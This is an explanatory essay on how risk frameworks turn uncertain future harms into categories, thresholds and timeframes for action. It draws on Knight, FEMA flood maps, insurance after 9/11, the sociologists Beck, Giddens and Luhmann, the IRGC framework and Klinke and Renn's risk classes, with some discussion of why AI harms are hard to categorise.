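# How risk frameworks turn uncertain future harms into categories for present action

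## What is the difference between an uncertain harm and a risk?

A risk framework is a set of rules for deciding which possible harms call for action now. Flood maps, food-safety limits and the European Union's AI Act are examples. Each starts with an uncertain harm, which is a worry, too vague to act on, that something may go wrong one day. The framework turns that worry into a risk, which is a description precise enough to base a duty on.

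A *harm* is damage to people, property, rights or institutions that has happened or could happen. A *hazard* is the thing or activity that can cause it. For example, a river is a hazard, and the damage it does when it floods a house is a harm. A river in an empty valley does very little harm however often it floods. A *risk* is a possible future harm that someone has described so that people can decide now what to do about it. In the narrow sense, that description gives the harm a probability and a severity.

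Writers on technology often confuse harms with risks. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as an AI harm, although an inadequate fail-safe hurts nobody until something fails. They think the confusion matters because a company that speaks only of risks can draw attention away from damage its products have already done.

Three further terms describe what may be missing when someone tries to turn a worry into a risk. Under *uncertainty*, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities: a town below an old dam knows that the dam may hold or fail, and may have no figure for either. *Ambiguity* is disagreement about which outcomes matter or how to describe them. An engineer may count flooded buildings while a resident minds most about the neighbourhood breaking up, and no amount of measuring will settle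 that between them. *Ignorance* is the state in which people know neither the probabilities nor the full list of outcomes. The firms that first sold chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, for instance, did not have the ozone layer on their list. (Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, later arranged these states of incomplete knowledge in a matrix.)

### Knight's distinction

The distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty goes back to the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he was trying to explain why businesses make profits at all, since under perfect competition prices should fall until they only cover costs. Knight thought the usual answer, that profit rewards risk, could not be right for any risk whose frequency the business knows.

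Knight borrows an example from an earlier economist. Champagne producers can't tell which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is practically constant from year to year, so they treat the loss as a cost like labour or glass and pass it on to customers. Fire insurance works the same way. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer that covers enough buildings can replace each owner's chance of loss with a fixed premium. Knight concluded that a measurable risk is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", and that profit has to come from decisions whose uncertainty can't be measured this way.

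Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the probability of a throw of a perfect die in advance, but finding the probability of a fire requires counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works can do neither and has to rely on an estimate. The cases differ in how well they can be grouped. Throws of a die are alike in every respect that matters. Buildings are only roughly alike, so insurers keep dividing them into finer classes and also adjust the rate for each building. The factory extension is so nearly unique that Knight saw no group to put it in.

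This part of Knight's argument matters most for risk frameworks because it means that a probability depends on how cases are first classified. If the group is badly chosen, the probability is misleading. In a textbook example that Knight repeats, American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This doesn't show whether the islands were healthy, because the population at home included infants and old people. Knight also admits that the boundary between his second and third kinds is a matter of degree, since one can always form a class by defining similarity loosely enough. Someone could count how many factory extensions had paid off, though Knight finds it hard to imagine anybody betting money on the result.

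Later economists mostly dropped the distinction. An article from SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, describes how it disappeared from the discipline in the decades after John Maynard Keynes, who had held a similar view. Knight anticipated the objection that people can put a number on any belief and calculate with it as they would with dice. Business people, he wrote, estimate their chances and also how far to trust that estimate, and the result has the same form as a probability. He held that the likeness ends there, because the figure isn't based on a group of similar cases. Readers of any risk assessment therefore need to check whether "a 5% chance" comes from 40 years of claims or from a confident guess, since the two look the same on paper.

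Knight conceded to his opponents that for a person facing a single decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The difference matters when someone has many cases to pool, as insurers and governments do but householders do not. Knight said almost nothing about ignorance. For completeness, he mentions events so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

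### Expected loss

Where figures for both probability and severity exist, the standard way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss = probability × severity

Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $80,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $80,000, or $800 a year, which is roughly what an insurer would have to collect from each such house to cover claims, not counting its own costs. If floods of several sizes are possible, multiplying the probability of each by its damage and adding the results gives the expected loss.

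Each kind of missing knowledge affects the formula differently. If the yearly chance could be anything from 0.1% to 5%, the expected loss could be anything from $80 to $4,000, and arithmetic can't determine which figure to use. If people disagree about what counts as severe, they will calculate different losses. Ignorance is worse, because the calculation omits any outcome that nobody has thought of, and nothing in the total shows that it is missing.

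A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a certain loss of $1,000 have the same expected value, but few families would treat them alike. Knight considered it a gain, other things equal, for a hundred people to lose $1,000 each instead of one person losing $100,000. Even with a good figure such as the $800, somebody still has to decide which houses to treat as one group, how high the chance must be before a duty follows, and over what period to count. These decisions are the three operations of a risk framework: naming a category, setting a threshold and fixing a timeframe.

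### The flood map

American flood maps, which affect millions of people, show all three. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws them for the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968. According to FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?*, engineers study how often a place floods, how high the water rises and how far it spreads, and FEMA then marks "special flood hazard areas" on the map.

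FEMA's *Flood Zones* defines the special flood hazard area as the land that would be under water in a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. The special flood hazard area is the category, 1% is the threshold, and a year is the timeframe. Land outside this area is a moderate hazard area if its yearly chance of flooding is at least 0.2%, and a minimal hazard area if the chance is lower.

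People chose the 1% flood standard, and it doesn't mark a physical change in the water. Berkeley County, South Carolina, tells its residents that the standard is a reasonable compromise between restricting building for safety and letting people profit from the floodplain.

The timeframe is a choice too, and it changes how the same hazard looks. If the chance of a flood is 1% each year, the chance of escaping one is 99%. The chance of escaping for 30 years, the length of a common American mortgage, is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, if the yearly chance stays constant and one year does not affect the next. So the chance of at least one flood is

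1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Over a century it is about 63%. Hence FEMA's preference for "1-percent annual chance flood" over the familiar "100-year flood", a name that invites people to think they are safe for a lifetime once the water has gone down. A year suits an insurer who renews policies annually. For a family deciding whether to buy, 30 years is surely the more informative period, and a household that would shrug at 1% may well think again at 26%.

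Two houses on the same street might have yearly chances of 1.1% and 0.9%, which put one just inside the line and the other just outside it. Over 30 years, the chances are about 28% and 24%. That difference is too small for either owner to notice and probably smaller than the error in the map.

The law treats them quite differently. If the first house is in a community that takes part in the program, the U.S. Code bars a regulated lender from making, extending or renewing a mortgage on it unless flood insurance covers the building. The cover must equal the outstanding loan or the program's maximum, whichever is less. *A Brief Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives that maximum as $250,000 for a single-family building, so a buyer who borrows $300,000 has to insure for $250,000. The lender must also warn the borrower in writing that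 the house is in the flood hazard area. If the lender later finds that the cover is missing, it must notify the owner. If the owner hasn't bought cover within 45 days, the lender must buy a policy itself and may charge the owner for it. This timeframe is a deadline for the response rather than a period for counting harm.

The line also determines where building rules apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025), a participating community must, among other things, require permits for development inside the area and require every new home there to have its lowest floor at or above the expected height of the 1% flood. But reviews that FEMA commissioned estimated that only 58% to 70% of buildings fully comply.

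The owner of the second house has none of these federal duties. That owner can buy flood insurance but doesn't have to, and most people in that position evidently go without it. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) cites a FEMA estimate that about 4% of American homeowners have flood insurance. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of a flood can therefore determine whether a flooded family has a policy to claim on.

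FEMA has removed part of this cliff at the zone boundary. A property's zone used to help set its premium. Under a newer method, Risk Rating 2.0, the premium depends on the features of the individual building, so two nearly identical houses should eventually pay nearly identical rates, though Congress's cap on yearly increases delays this. The boundary still decides who must insure, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Premiums can vary gradually with the hazard, but a lender has to tell a borrower whether insurance is required, and everyone can read the same answer from a line on a public map. The rule is clear as a result, although it can treat nearly identical houses on opposite sides of the line differently.

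The line can also become outdated, since new building upstream may change where the water goes. The Congressional Research Service reports that most communities have maps from the past 15 to 20 years, but that some rural maps date from the 1980s and a revision can take more than six years. Owners can ask FEMA to correct the map if their land is higher than it shows.

Floods also expose a weakness in pooling. One champagne bottle can burst without affecting the next, but a hurricane can flood thousands of houses in a night. In 2025 the program had about 4.7 million policies and owed the Treasury $22.5 billion, even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt after the 2017 hurricanes. Some of that debt comes from premiums set below the true cost, and much of the rest comes from losses that happen together, which an average yearly figure doesn't show.

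### Why AI is a harder case

The flood map has faults, but it is based on records of past floods in a valley that changes slowly. There are few past cases of harm from AI, and hardly any of the gravest harms, so nobody can collect a large group of similar cases and count how often harm occurred. Knight would have classed most figures for AI harms as estimates, and people disagree about how far to trust such estimates.

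AI also changes while people are still counting its harms. A 20-month-old assessment of an AI model may describe a product that its developer has since replaced, whereas a flood map may still be usable after 20 years. Pownall and Kanayama expect new harms to keep emerging as the technology evolves, which makes the risks hard even to define. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu argue in *The terminology of AI regulation* that regulators should concentrate on risks, before harms occur, because advanced systems present problems that nobody can yet predict. The advice is sensible but awkward, because the unpredictability that makes early action attractive also prevents regulators from estimating the probability of harm.

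The category is also hard to define. Coleman and her co-authors describe AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can affect an entire economy. The same model can draft a letter, rank job applicants or help someone write malicious code. Categorizing by model groups all these uses together, while categorizing by use has to allow for uses that nobody has tried yet.

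## Why do modern societies treat future harm as a matter for present decisions?

A medieval farmer who lost a crop to a flood could see the loss as God's will and pray for a better year. A farmer who loses one today is more likely to ask who let developers build upstream, why nobody raised the riverbank and whether the insurer will pay. The damage may be the same, but the modern farmer believes that somebody could have decided differently.

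Since the 1980s, scholars have explained this change in several ways. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that the hazards themselves had changed, because industry and science now produce so many of them. Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, thought a change in how people attribute harm was more important. François Ewald, a French historian of insurance, and Pat O'Malley, a criminologist, followed the philosopher Michel Foucault in studying risk as a technique for governing people.

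### Hazards that outgrow insurance

Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of his book *Risk Society*, argued that advanced industry produces risks as systematically as it produces wealth. Societies short of goods argue mainly about how to share them, but as need becomes less pressing, people argue more about who has to live with the pollution and radiation that came with growth. Beck considered the risks Columbus took personal, whereas radioactive waste can harm people who had no part in producing it. The book appeared in German soon after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which spread fallout over countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its reactors.

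Beck accepted that famine and plague had once made life more precarious, but he thought newer hazards broke a bargain that industrial societies had come to rely on. Under this bargain, people put up with dangerous factories because experts could estimate how often accidents would happen and somebody would pay for the damage. If a boiler exploded, insurance could pay to rebuild the workshop and support the injured.

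Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, explained how this bargain fails. Climate change crosses borders, nuclear waste stays harmful for longer than anyone can plan for, and a financial crisis has too many causes for anyone to reliably say who brought it about. Past experience gives no reliable probability for such harms, and money can't compensate for irreversible ones. Beck also thought that trial and error stops working, since nobody can allow just a little nuclear energy or genetically modified food. That goes too far, because governments license research reactors and field trials of crops. The argument is more convincing for greenhouse gases, because there is only one atmosphere to test them on.

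Beck proposed identifying hazards of this kind by checking whether private insurers would cover them. Nuclear power was one of his main examples. In 1957 the US Congress limited what reactor operators would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage.

His other examples are less clear-cut. Chemists did not suggest that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer until 1974, about 45 years after the coolant was discovered. But governments agreed to phase the chemicals out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, so existing institutions could act on a global hazard once scientists had identified it.

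Some critics thought such worries were possible only in rich, safe societies. At a British conference, a colleague asked Beck whether his theory reflected a German taste for security and wealth, and said that Britain couldn't afford to be a risk society. A couple of months later, Britain had a crisis over BSE, a cattle disease that people could catch from beef. Beck enjoyed the irony, but a single food scare isn't enough to prove his theory of modern society.

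In *Against Beck* (2006), the philosophers Scott Campbell and Greg Currie reject Beck's criticism of risk analysis altogether. They think he distorts the use of probability, and they defend allowing acceptable levels of exposure to toxic chemicals, which he considered wrong. They also accuse him of misunderstanding the basics of insurance. Insurers' response to the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 is a good test of that last complaint.

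### Did insurers give up on terrorism?

Insurers' response to terrorism in 2001 at first seemed to confirm Beck's theory. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, a paper from the Wharton School, reports that insurers had sold property policies against "all perils" for seven decades without excluding terrorism. According to *Terrorism Insurance 2005*, an article by Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan in the magazine *Regulation*, the Insurance Services Office, acting for insurers, asked every state in October 2001 for permission to exclude it. The industry argued that large-scale terrorism was too uncertain for the private sector to insure alone.

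Some insurers still offered terrorism cover, but it was expensive. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan cite an offer of $150 million of cover for a premium of $6.9 million a year. The premium is 4.6% of the cover, so leaving aside its own costs, the insurer would break even if terrorists caused a total loss about once every 22 years. The record of past attacks could hardly have supported such a figure, so the insurer based its premium on what Knight would call an estimate.

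Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, concluded that much of what happened next contradicted Beck. The insurance system had compensated the losses from the attacks reasonably well, and insurers and the government then reorganized the market so that cover continued in many settings. The government was the "ultimate risk manager". The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the federal government to sharing very large losses.

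Beck could reply that a market needing Treasury backing has failed his test. By 2009 he had also narrowed his claim, writing in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* only that the new hazards are no longer insurable "in their ultimate effects", which allows for insurance against smaller losses. The industry's own views partly support this narrower claim. Global Finance's *Terrorism Insurance / Holes in the Safety Net* cites an OECD study which found that insurers generally considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks uninsurable and excluded them from most policies. The legal information service i-law reports that the secretary general of the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, similarly held that society has to bear the ultimate uninsurable risk.

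Even so, a refusal by private insurers is weak evidence that a hazard is new or industrial. Floods are ancient, and the American flood program exists because private companies mostly wouldn't cover them. A refusal is also an unreliable measure of the hazard. The Wharton paper gives a behavioural explanation for both the decades of cover and the later exclusions, and insurers can change their minds in a few weeks when the hazard hasn't changed.

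Financial companies have also found new ways to pay for disasters. *Catastrophe risk* (Bougen, 2003) links the growth of these methods both to fears that catastrophes are uninsurable and to the ingenuity of capitalism. Investors in catastrophe bonds, for example, earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. So whether people can insure against a hazard depends on the price, who else will share the loss and what a government will promise, as well as on the hazard itself.

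Ericson and Doyle also found that the insurance system is fragile, because insurers' decisions under uncertainty can create shortages of cover and exclude some customers. A building owner who can't get cover may be unable to get a loan either, whatever the true chance of an attack.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

Beck came to put less weight on the physical hazard and more on people's expectation of it. He insisted that risk means the anticipation of catastrophe, and that people who expect disaster feel compelled to act whether or not the world is objectively safer than before. In *World at Risk*, a paper based on a 2008 lecture, he called the process by which a possible disaster becomes real to the public "staging", though he did not mean that anyone was faking the threat. For example, television pictures of the World Trade Center collapsing showed people everywhere an attack in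 one city, and from then on they expected more attacks.

Airport security illustrates this. In the summer of 2006, British police arrested people suspected of planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. The attack never took place, but about three months later the European Union restricted the liquids that passengers could carry into the cabin, and millions of people changed how they packed.

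This later view also explains why societies fear different things. Beck thought Europeans worried more about the climate and Americans more about terrorism, and that each side considered the other hysterical. When nobody can calculate a probability, such beliefs have more influence. Politicians then tend to overreact, since voters punish them more for a disaster they ignored than for a precaution that proved unnecessary.

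Campbell and Currie object that Beck confuses risk with the perception of risk. If a risk exists only when people anticipate it, then chlorofluorocarbons, Beck's own example, posed no risk to the ozone layer before 1974, although the gases were already in the air. Distinguishing hazard from risk mostly resolves this difficulty, because the hazard existed from the start and became a risk when chemists described it. Beck often used one word for both, so it is hard to tell whether he is claiming that dangers have increased or that people worry about them more.

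### A society preoccupied with the future

Giddens described a risk society as one "increasingly preoccupied with the future (and also with safety)" and said that this preoccupation generates the notion of risk. A society can therefore become a risk society even as its members live longer and more safely than their grandparents did.

Anthony Giddens distinguished external risk, which people experience as coming from nature or fate, from manufactured risk, which human knowledge and technology create. A bad harvest is the traditional example of an external risk, and a reactor accident is a manufactured one. Manufactured risks often come from technologies only a few years old, so people don't have a long record to consult as they do for harvests.

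Giddens also thought that modern people keep studying their own society and changing it in response. Someone who marries today has probably seen the divorce figures, and may sign a prenuptial agreement because of them. The same thing happens on a larger scale. In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, learned that their homes stood near a buried chemical dump. The scandal helped bring about a 1980 federal law for cleaning up such sites, and companies now have to consider that law before they bury waste.

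Officials deciding whether to warn of an epidemic risk criticism either way. If they issue a warning and people take precautions, few may fall ill, and critics will accuse the officials of scaremongering. If they keep quiet and many people fall ill, critics will accuse them of a cover-up. Giddens saw that a successful warning removes the evidence that it was needed. A record of few accidents may therefore mean that a safety rule works or that the hazard was never serious, and the record alone can't show which.

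Giddens was more optimistic about risk than Beck. He considered the risks that investors and inventors take on purpose essential to a dynamic economy, as long as somebody keeps them within limits. He also thought class still mattered a good deal, while Beck expected some hazards to reach rich and poor alike. The evidence supports Giddens on this point. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, residents without cars or savings had the most trouble leaving, and Beck himself later wrote that catastrophic risk follows the poor.

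Katrina also shows a weakness in the distinction between external and manufactured risk. The hurricane was natural, but engineers had designed the levees that failed and planners had allowed housing on low ground. Most floods combine the two kinds of risk in this way. The anthropologist Mary Douglas objected more broadly that every society picks out certain dangers and uses them to assign blame, so the modern preoccupation with risk is not as new as it looks. Beck answered that earlier societies mostly blamed gods, demons or nature, while modern ones blame the people who made a decision.

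### Who decides and who is affected

Luhmann made that blame the centre of his theory. Luhmann, in *Risk*, treated risk as the possibility that a decision will have unexpected, unlikely and harmful consequences which people can attribute to whoever made it. If they attribute the possible harm to something outside their own decisions, he called it a *danger*. The same nuclear plant can be a risk to the minister who approves it and a danger to a family living nearby. (Beck used the words differently, calling natural threats dangers and man-made ones risks, so for him the plant is a risk to everybody.)

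*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction with a well-known example of Luhmann's. Before umbrellas existed, a person caught in the rain got wet. Once shops sell umbrellas, someone who leaves home without one risks getting wet, because getting wet now follows from a decision. Prenatal tests have had a similar effect. Parents who refuse a test have still made a decision, and they take the risk of not knowing what it would have found.

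New knowledge and technology create risks even when they make people safer, and they leave no option free of risk. A government that builds nuclear plants risks an accident, and one that closes them risks depending on other energy sources.

Luhmann distinguished the future as people imagine it now, which he called the present future, from the future presents that later arrive. Suppose engineers approve a dam in 1960 after studying 50 years of rainfall, and it fails in a storm in 2020. The engineers had to rely on the future they could picture in 1960, but a public inquiry will judge them with knowledge of the storm. More careful forecasting can narrow this gap but not close it, because some of what happens later depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. People who make decisions know that others may blame them afterwards, which is part of why the decisions feel risky.

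On Luhmann's account, more safety information can't end a conflict between the people who make a decision and the people it affects. A test can show that an accident is less likely or less severe than people feared, but the family near the nuclear plant also objects that somebody else made the choice, and the test doesn't change that. Further research may even add to the conflict, because it tends to uncover new unknowns.

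*Healthy distrust in AI systems* gives the example of a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict which illnesses a customer will develop, and raises the premium or refuses cover on that basis. The insurer takes a risk. It can compare the errors with the savings, and change how it uses the system or drop it. The customer, by contrast, faces a danger, because the consequences come from a decision the customer had no part in.

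Paaßen and colleagues argue that the customer may have good reason to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it. The insurer has a financial motive to overestimate illness, the customer can't see how the system reached its score, and the customer may think a machine should never make such a decision. A certificate of accuracy helps with the first worry but does little about the other two. They add that, on Luhmann's view, expecting people in the customer's position to trust AI is meaningless, because trust applies only to people who choose to take a risk.

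This conclusion is probably too strong. Most people drink tap water although a utility decides how to treat it, and regular tests seem to keep them content. So safety information can calm a conflict even if it can't remove the difference between deciding and being affected. That difference can also shrink. When a customer can refuse the score, appeal to a human or move to another insurer, part of the danger becomes a risk, because the customer now has some decisions to make. The size of that part depends on whether the other insurers use the same system.

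Beck criticized Luhmann on different grounds, accusing him in a 2009 article of holding that what can't be controlled isn't real. Luhmann had described the economy, politics, law and science as separate systems, each of which can respond to an environmental hazard only in its own terms. An economy, for example, responds to a polluted river only when the pollution affects prices. Beck summed up this position as "Silence decontaminates!" and took it to mean that protesters were the real source of trouble.

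Beck's jibe is unfair, because Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger is compatible with the fact that pollution makes people ill. But Beck had found a real gap: the distinction shows who will blame whom, but doesn't show how much harm there is to be blamed for. It treats a resident's fear of a leaking reactor the same as a fear of a harmless phone mast.

Beck argued that when the separate systems of science, business, politics and law each help produce a hazard, they share responsibility for it, but nobody has to answer for the result. He called this "organized irresponsibility".

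### Turning accidents into premiums

Ewald, who approached risk through the history of insurance, argued that nothing is a risk in itself, but anything can become one depending on how people analyse it. Insurers make an event a risk by treating it as calculable, as something that happens to a group, and as a loss of money.

Industrial accidents show how the technique works. In nineteenth-century France, an injured worker who wanted compensation generally had to prove that the employer was at fault. The court looked at one accident and asked who had caused it. An insurer asks instead how many such accidents happen in a year. Suppose that 20,000 people work in a trade and 60 of them suffer a disabling injury each year, for which each receives an average of $30,000. The rate and the premium are then

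rate = 60 ÷ 20,000 = 0.3% a year

premium = 0.003 × $30,000 = $90 per worker

before the insurer's costs. The accident has become a rate, the rate has become a premium, and the worker has an entitlement to the money that no longer depends on proving who was careless.

A French law of 1898, which Ewald studied, put this into practice. It made employers pay fixed benefits for accidents at work without proof of fault. Workers left permanently unable to work received a pension of two-thirds of their previous wages, and those temporarily unable to work generally received half pay. The benefits didn't cover the whole loss, but they were far more dependable than a lawsuit. The law also made accidents a normal cost of industry, much as burst bottles were for Knight's champagne makers.

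Scholars who follow Foucault count any organized attempt to guide how people behave as "government," and insurance often guides behavior. An insurer can influence safety at a sawmill without giving orders by charging a lower premium once the mill installs guards on its saws. The insurer also has to decide which workers to group together. Under a single national rate, clerks help pay for sawyers' injuries, while under separate rates each trade pays for its own.

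O'Malley showed that the same technique can serve quite different political aims. Social insurance spreads losses over a whole population. From the 1980s, governments in several countries encouraged people to protect themselves instead, by buying private cover or fitting better locks. O'Malley called this *prudentialism*, because it makes avoiding harm a duty of the prudent individual. He also pointed out that calculation is only one way to govern the future. Liberal governments have long expected traders and entrepreneurs to use judgment and foresight where no statistics exist, as Knight's manufacturer had to do.

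O'Malley's point makes Beck's limit less restrictive, because institutions still act when they lack statistics. Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, traces another method they use, which he calls "enactment". In the late 1940s, American civil defence planners had to estimate the effects of a nuclear attack on their cities with no useful record to draw on. The approach spread to natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, and then to terrorism. Global Finance describes a commercial model that let insurers estimate the losses from 30 kinds of attack. Insurers can base prices on such a model, though estimates of damage are easier to defend than estimates of how often terrorists will strike.

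This approach explains how people make a risk calculable better than it explains why the calculation sometimes fails. The American flood program has rates, premiums and entitlements, yet hurricanes have helped put it deep in debt. Ewald also came to see limits. He wrote that when a harm may be irreversible, the logic of compensation gives way to precaution, which requires people to consider what they only suspect.

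### Real dangers, attributions or techniques?

These writers all agree that future harm becomes a matter for decision when people believe that someone could act differently now. They also agree that multiplying probability by severity leaves something out, but they disagree about what.

These theorists would approach the health insurer's AI score differently. Beck and Giddens would ask what harm the new technology does and whether anyone has enough experience to judge it. Luhmann would expect customers to keep objecting even if the score were accurate, because the insurer made the decision. Ewald and O'Malley would look at how the score changes the risk pool. An insurer that used to charge everyone in a large group the same premium can now set a separate premium for each member, so a person with a high score pays more even if nobody in the group has become sicker.

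A regulator could reasonably share all of these concerns. The disagreement is over whether a society can be mistaken about its risks. If risks are real dangers, people can overlook or exaggerate them, and research can correct the mistake. This is harder to claim if a risk is only a way of attributing harm or a technique for managing it. The most sensible position seems to be that a hazard is real whatever people think of it, while a risk is a description people write in order to act. A poor description can then itself do damage, for instance by leaving out a harm or putting someone in the wrong group.

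So it matters who writes the description. Beck called the rules and institutions that settle this "relations of definition". He asked who determines that a product is hazardous, who has a right to the information, what counts as proof and who decides on compensation. Unless the law intervenes, the insurer answers most of these questions itself. It holds the data, chooses which illnesses to predict and decides what would show that a score was wrong.

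## How does a vague worry become a category of risk?

Parents at a primary school notice that many of the children have asthma, and they suspect the factory across the road. Before the local council can treat this suspicion as a risk, somebody has to say what is dangerous, what it endangers and how it could cause harm.

Stephen Hilgartner, an American sociologist of science, argued in 1992 that a risk includes a thing that people think is dangerous, a harm that might follow and a claim that the thing could cause the harm. Building on this, *A relational theory of risk* (Boholm and Corvellec, 2011) distinguishes a *risk object*, which is a hazard as somebody has described it, from the *object at risk* that it threatens. An object at risk can be anything that people value, such as a life, a forest or a company.

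The factory's owners can attack any part of the parents' claim. They can say that the chimney gives off only steam, in which case there is no risk object, or that children in towns without a factory have asthma just as often, in which case the causal link fails. Nobody is likely to argue that children's lungs don't matter, but the council might have dismissed a complaint about damage to the lichen on the playground wall. If any one of these replies succeeds, the council no longer has a risk to deal with, even though the children may still be coughing.

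The causal link between a suspected hazard and harm is often the hardest part to establish. Boholm and Corvellec (2015), in *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, think this is why scientific experts have so much influence over which risks a society manages. Heyman, Alaszewski and Brown (2012), in *Health care through the lens of risk*, describe people who believe that electromagnetic fields make them ill and who try to convince others by using detectors that make a lot of noise near a field. The noise shows that a field is present, which few people doubted, but not that the field harms anyone.

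### From sticky notes to a list

Organisations also define risks by deciding what they can act on. In March 2007, Boholm watched about 15 officials and consultants begin planning a stretch of railway north of Gothenburg, Sweden. Each wrote possible risks on sticky notes and said what each risk threatened, such as the schedule, the budget or the environment. Groups then had to mark every risk red, yellow or green.

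At a railway planning meeting, someone asked whether heavy rain should count as a risk. An official answered that the group should concentrate on what the planning could influence. Three weeks later, the notes had become a list of 125 risks in the Rail Administration's standard template. Limiting the discussion this way was sensible, but the list was not a full account of what could go wrong, because rain can delay a railway whether or not planners can influence it.

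People have to turn a list of worries into categories before they can count anything. Knight had seen that a rate depends on how people group the cases, and Heyman and colleagues break that grouping into steps. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its patients fall. Managers have to decide that falls are worth recording, decide whether sliding off a chair is a fall, and agree to count a fall that bruises a knee the same as one that breaks a hip.

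Heyman and colleagues also cite a finding that 95% of Australian teachers regularly reported symptoms that would have justified a diagnosis of depression. Unless nearly every teacher in Australia was ill, the category had come to include ordinary gloom.

Almost anything might happen, so somebody has to choose which possibilities deserve a category. Some organisations publish their criteria, as OpenAI does for the harms its models might cause. Others start from a solution they already have. A drug company with a new product, for instance, has a reason to say that the condition it treats is serious and common.

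### Four procedures

Scholars of risk governance, who study how societies make decisions about risks, have tried to make this process more orderly. In 2005, the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a foundation in Switzerland, published a framework that is now widely used. A team of experts under the German sociologist Ortwin Renn developed it to be adaptable to many kinds of risk (IRGC, 2017).

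The IRGC framework has four phases. In pre-assessment, the people involved agree on what the problem is. In appraisal, scientists estimate the possible harm, and other researchers find out what the public is worried about. In evaluation, officials use these results to judge whether the risk is acceptable as it stands, tolerable with safeguards or intolerable. In management, they choose whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else or retain it. Throughout, they are supposed to communicate openly and involve the people affected.

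Pre-assessment probably matters most for making categories, because it determines what scientists will measure. If a council frames local asthma as a problem of factory smoke, for example, it may never test for traffic fumes.

Andy Stirling's matrix is for checking how much is known before choosing a method. It crosses knowledge of outcomes with knowledge of probabilities.

| | People agree on the possible outcomes | People don't know or don't agree on the outcomes |
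|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Multiplying probability by severity suits only the problems that Stirling classes as risk. Under uncertainty, he recommends working through several scenarios and checking how far the answer depends on each assumption. Under ambiguity, people who disagree can compare the options by their own criteria, which keeps their disagreement visible in the result. Under ignorance, he recommends watching for surprises and making choices that can be reversed. Stirling complains that institutions like to treat every problem as risk because a single figure is easier to defend.

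Scoones and Stirling (2020) argue in *The Politics of Uncertainty* that growing uncertainty calls less for tighter control than for a more collective politics of responsibility and care. That is little help to an official who has to decide within days whether butchers may sell cattle brains. The matrix is more practical, although the official still has to decide which cell applies.

In *Prometheus unbound* (1999), Andreas Klinke and Renn sort the hazards themselves into six classes with names from Greek legend. They start with the probability and extent of the damage and how sure experts are of each. They then add other criteria, including how far the damage would spread, how long it would last, whether anyone could undo it, how long it would take to appear and how strongly the public would react.

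| Class | Probability | Damage | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low, fairly certain | Very large, fairly certain | Failure of a large dam | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | Large, fairly certain | Volcanic eruption | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain, possibly large | Release of genetically modified crops | Precautionary |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain, but widespread and lasting | Chemicals that persist in the environment | Precautionary |
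| Cassandra | High | Large, but long delayed | Climate change | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low | Small, though the public is alarmed | Radiation from mobile phones | Discursive |

Klinke and Renn name classes of risk after Greek stories. Damocles, who dined beneath a sword hung by a single hair, stands for the threat of disaster, and the one-eyed Cyclops stands for risks whose damage is known but whose probability is not. For both classes, they recommend a risk-based strategy, in which engineers and scientists make the possible disaster smaller or find out how likely it is. The Pythia, the oracle at Delphi who gave obscure answers, stands for risks that are poorly understood, and Pandora's box stands for harm that cannot be undone. For these two classes, they recommend precaution, which means limiting the activity, looking for substitutes and proceeding in small steps.

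The Cassandra class, named after the prophet nobody believed, covers distant harms that people don't take seriously. The Medusa class, named after the monster whose looks turned people to stone, covers harms that people fear more than the evidence warrants. Klinke and Renn recommend discussion for both, to get people to take the first kind of harm seriously and to build trust about the second. The Medusa class is the most debatable of the six, because anyone who puts electromagnetic fields in it has already decided that the experts are right about the causal link and the people who fear the fields are wrong.

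Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two British scholars of regulation, divided a regulator's work into five tasks, which Fry (2025) lists in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. A regulator has to define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk to tolerate (sometimes as a numerical limit), assess the risks, sort them into categories, and link each category to its institutions and resources. Suppose a city has 2,000 restaurants and ten inspectors. Sorting the restaurants by risk is useful only if it changes the inspectors' schedule, for example from visiting every restaurant once a year to visiting the worst 200 every month and the rest every few years.

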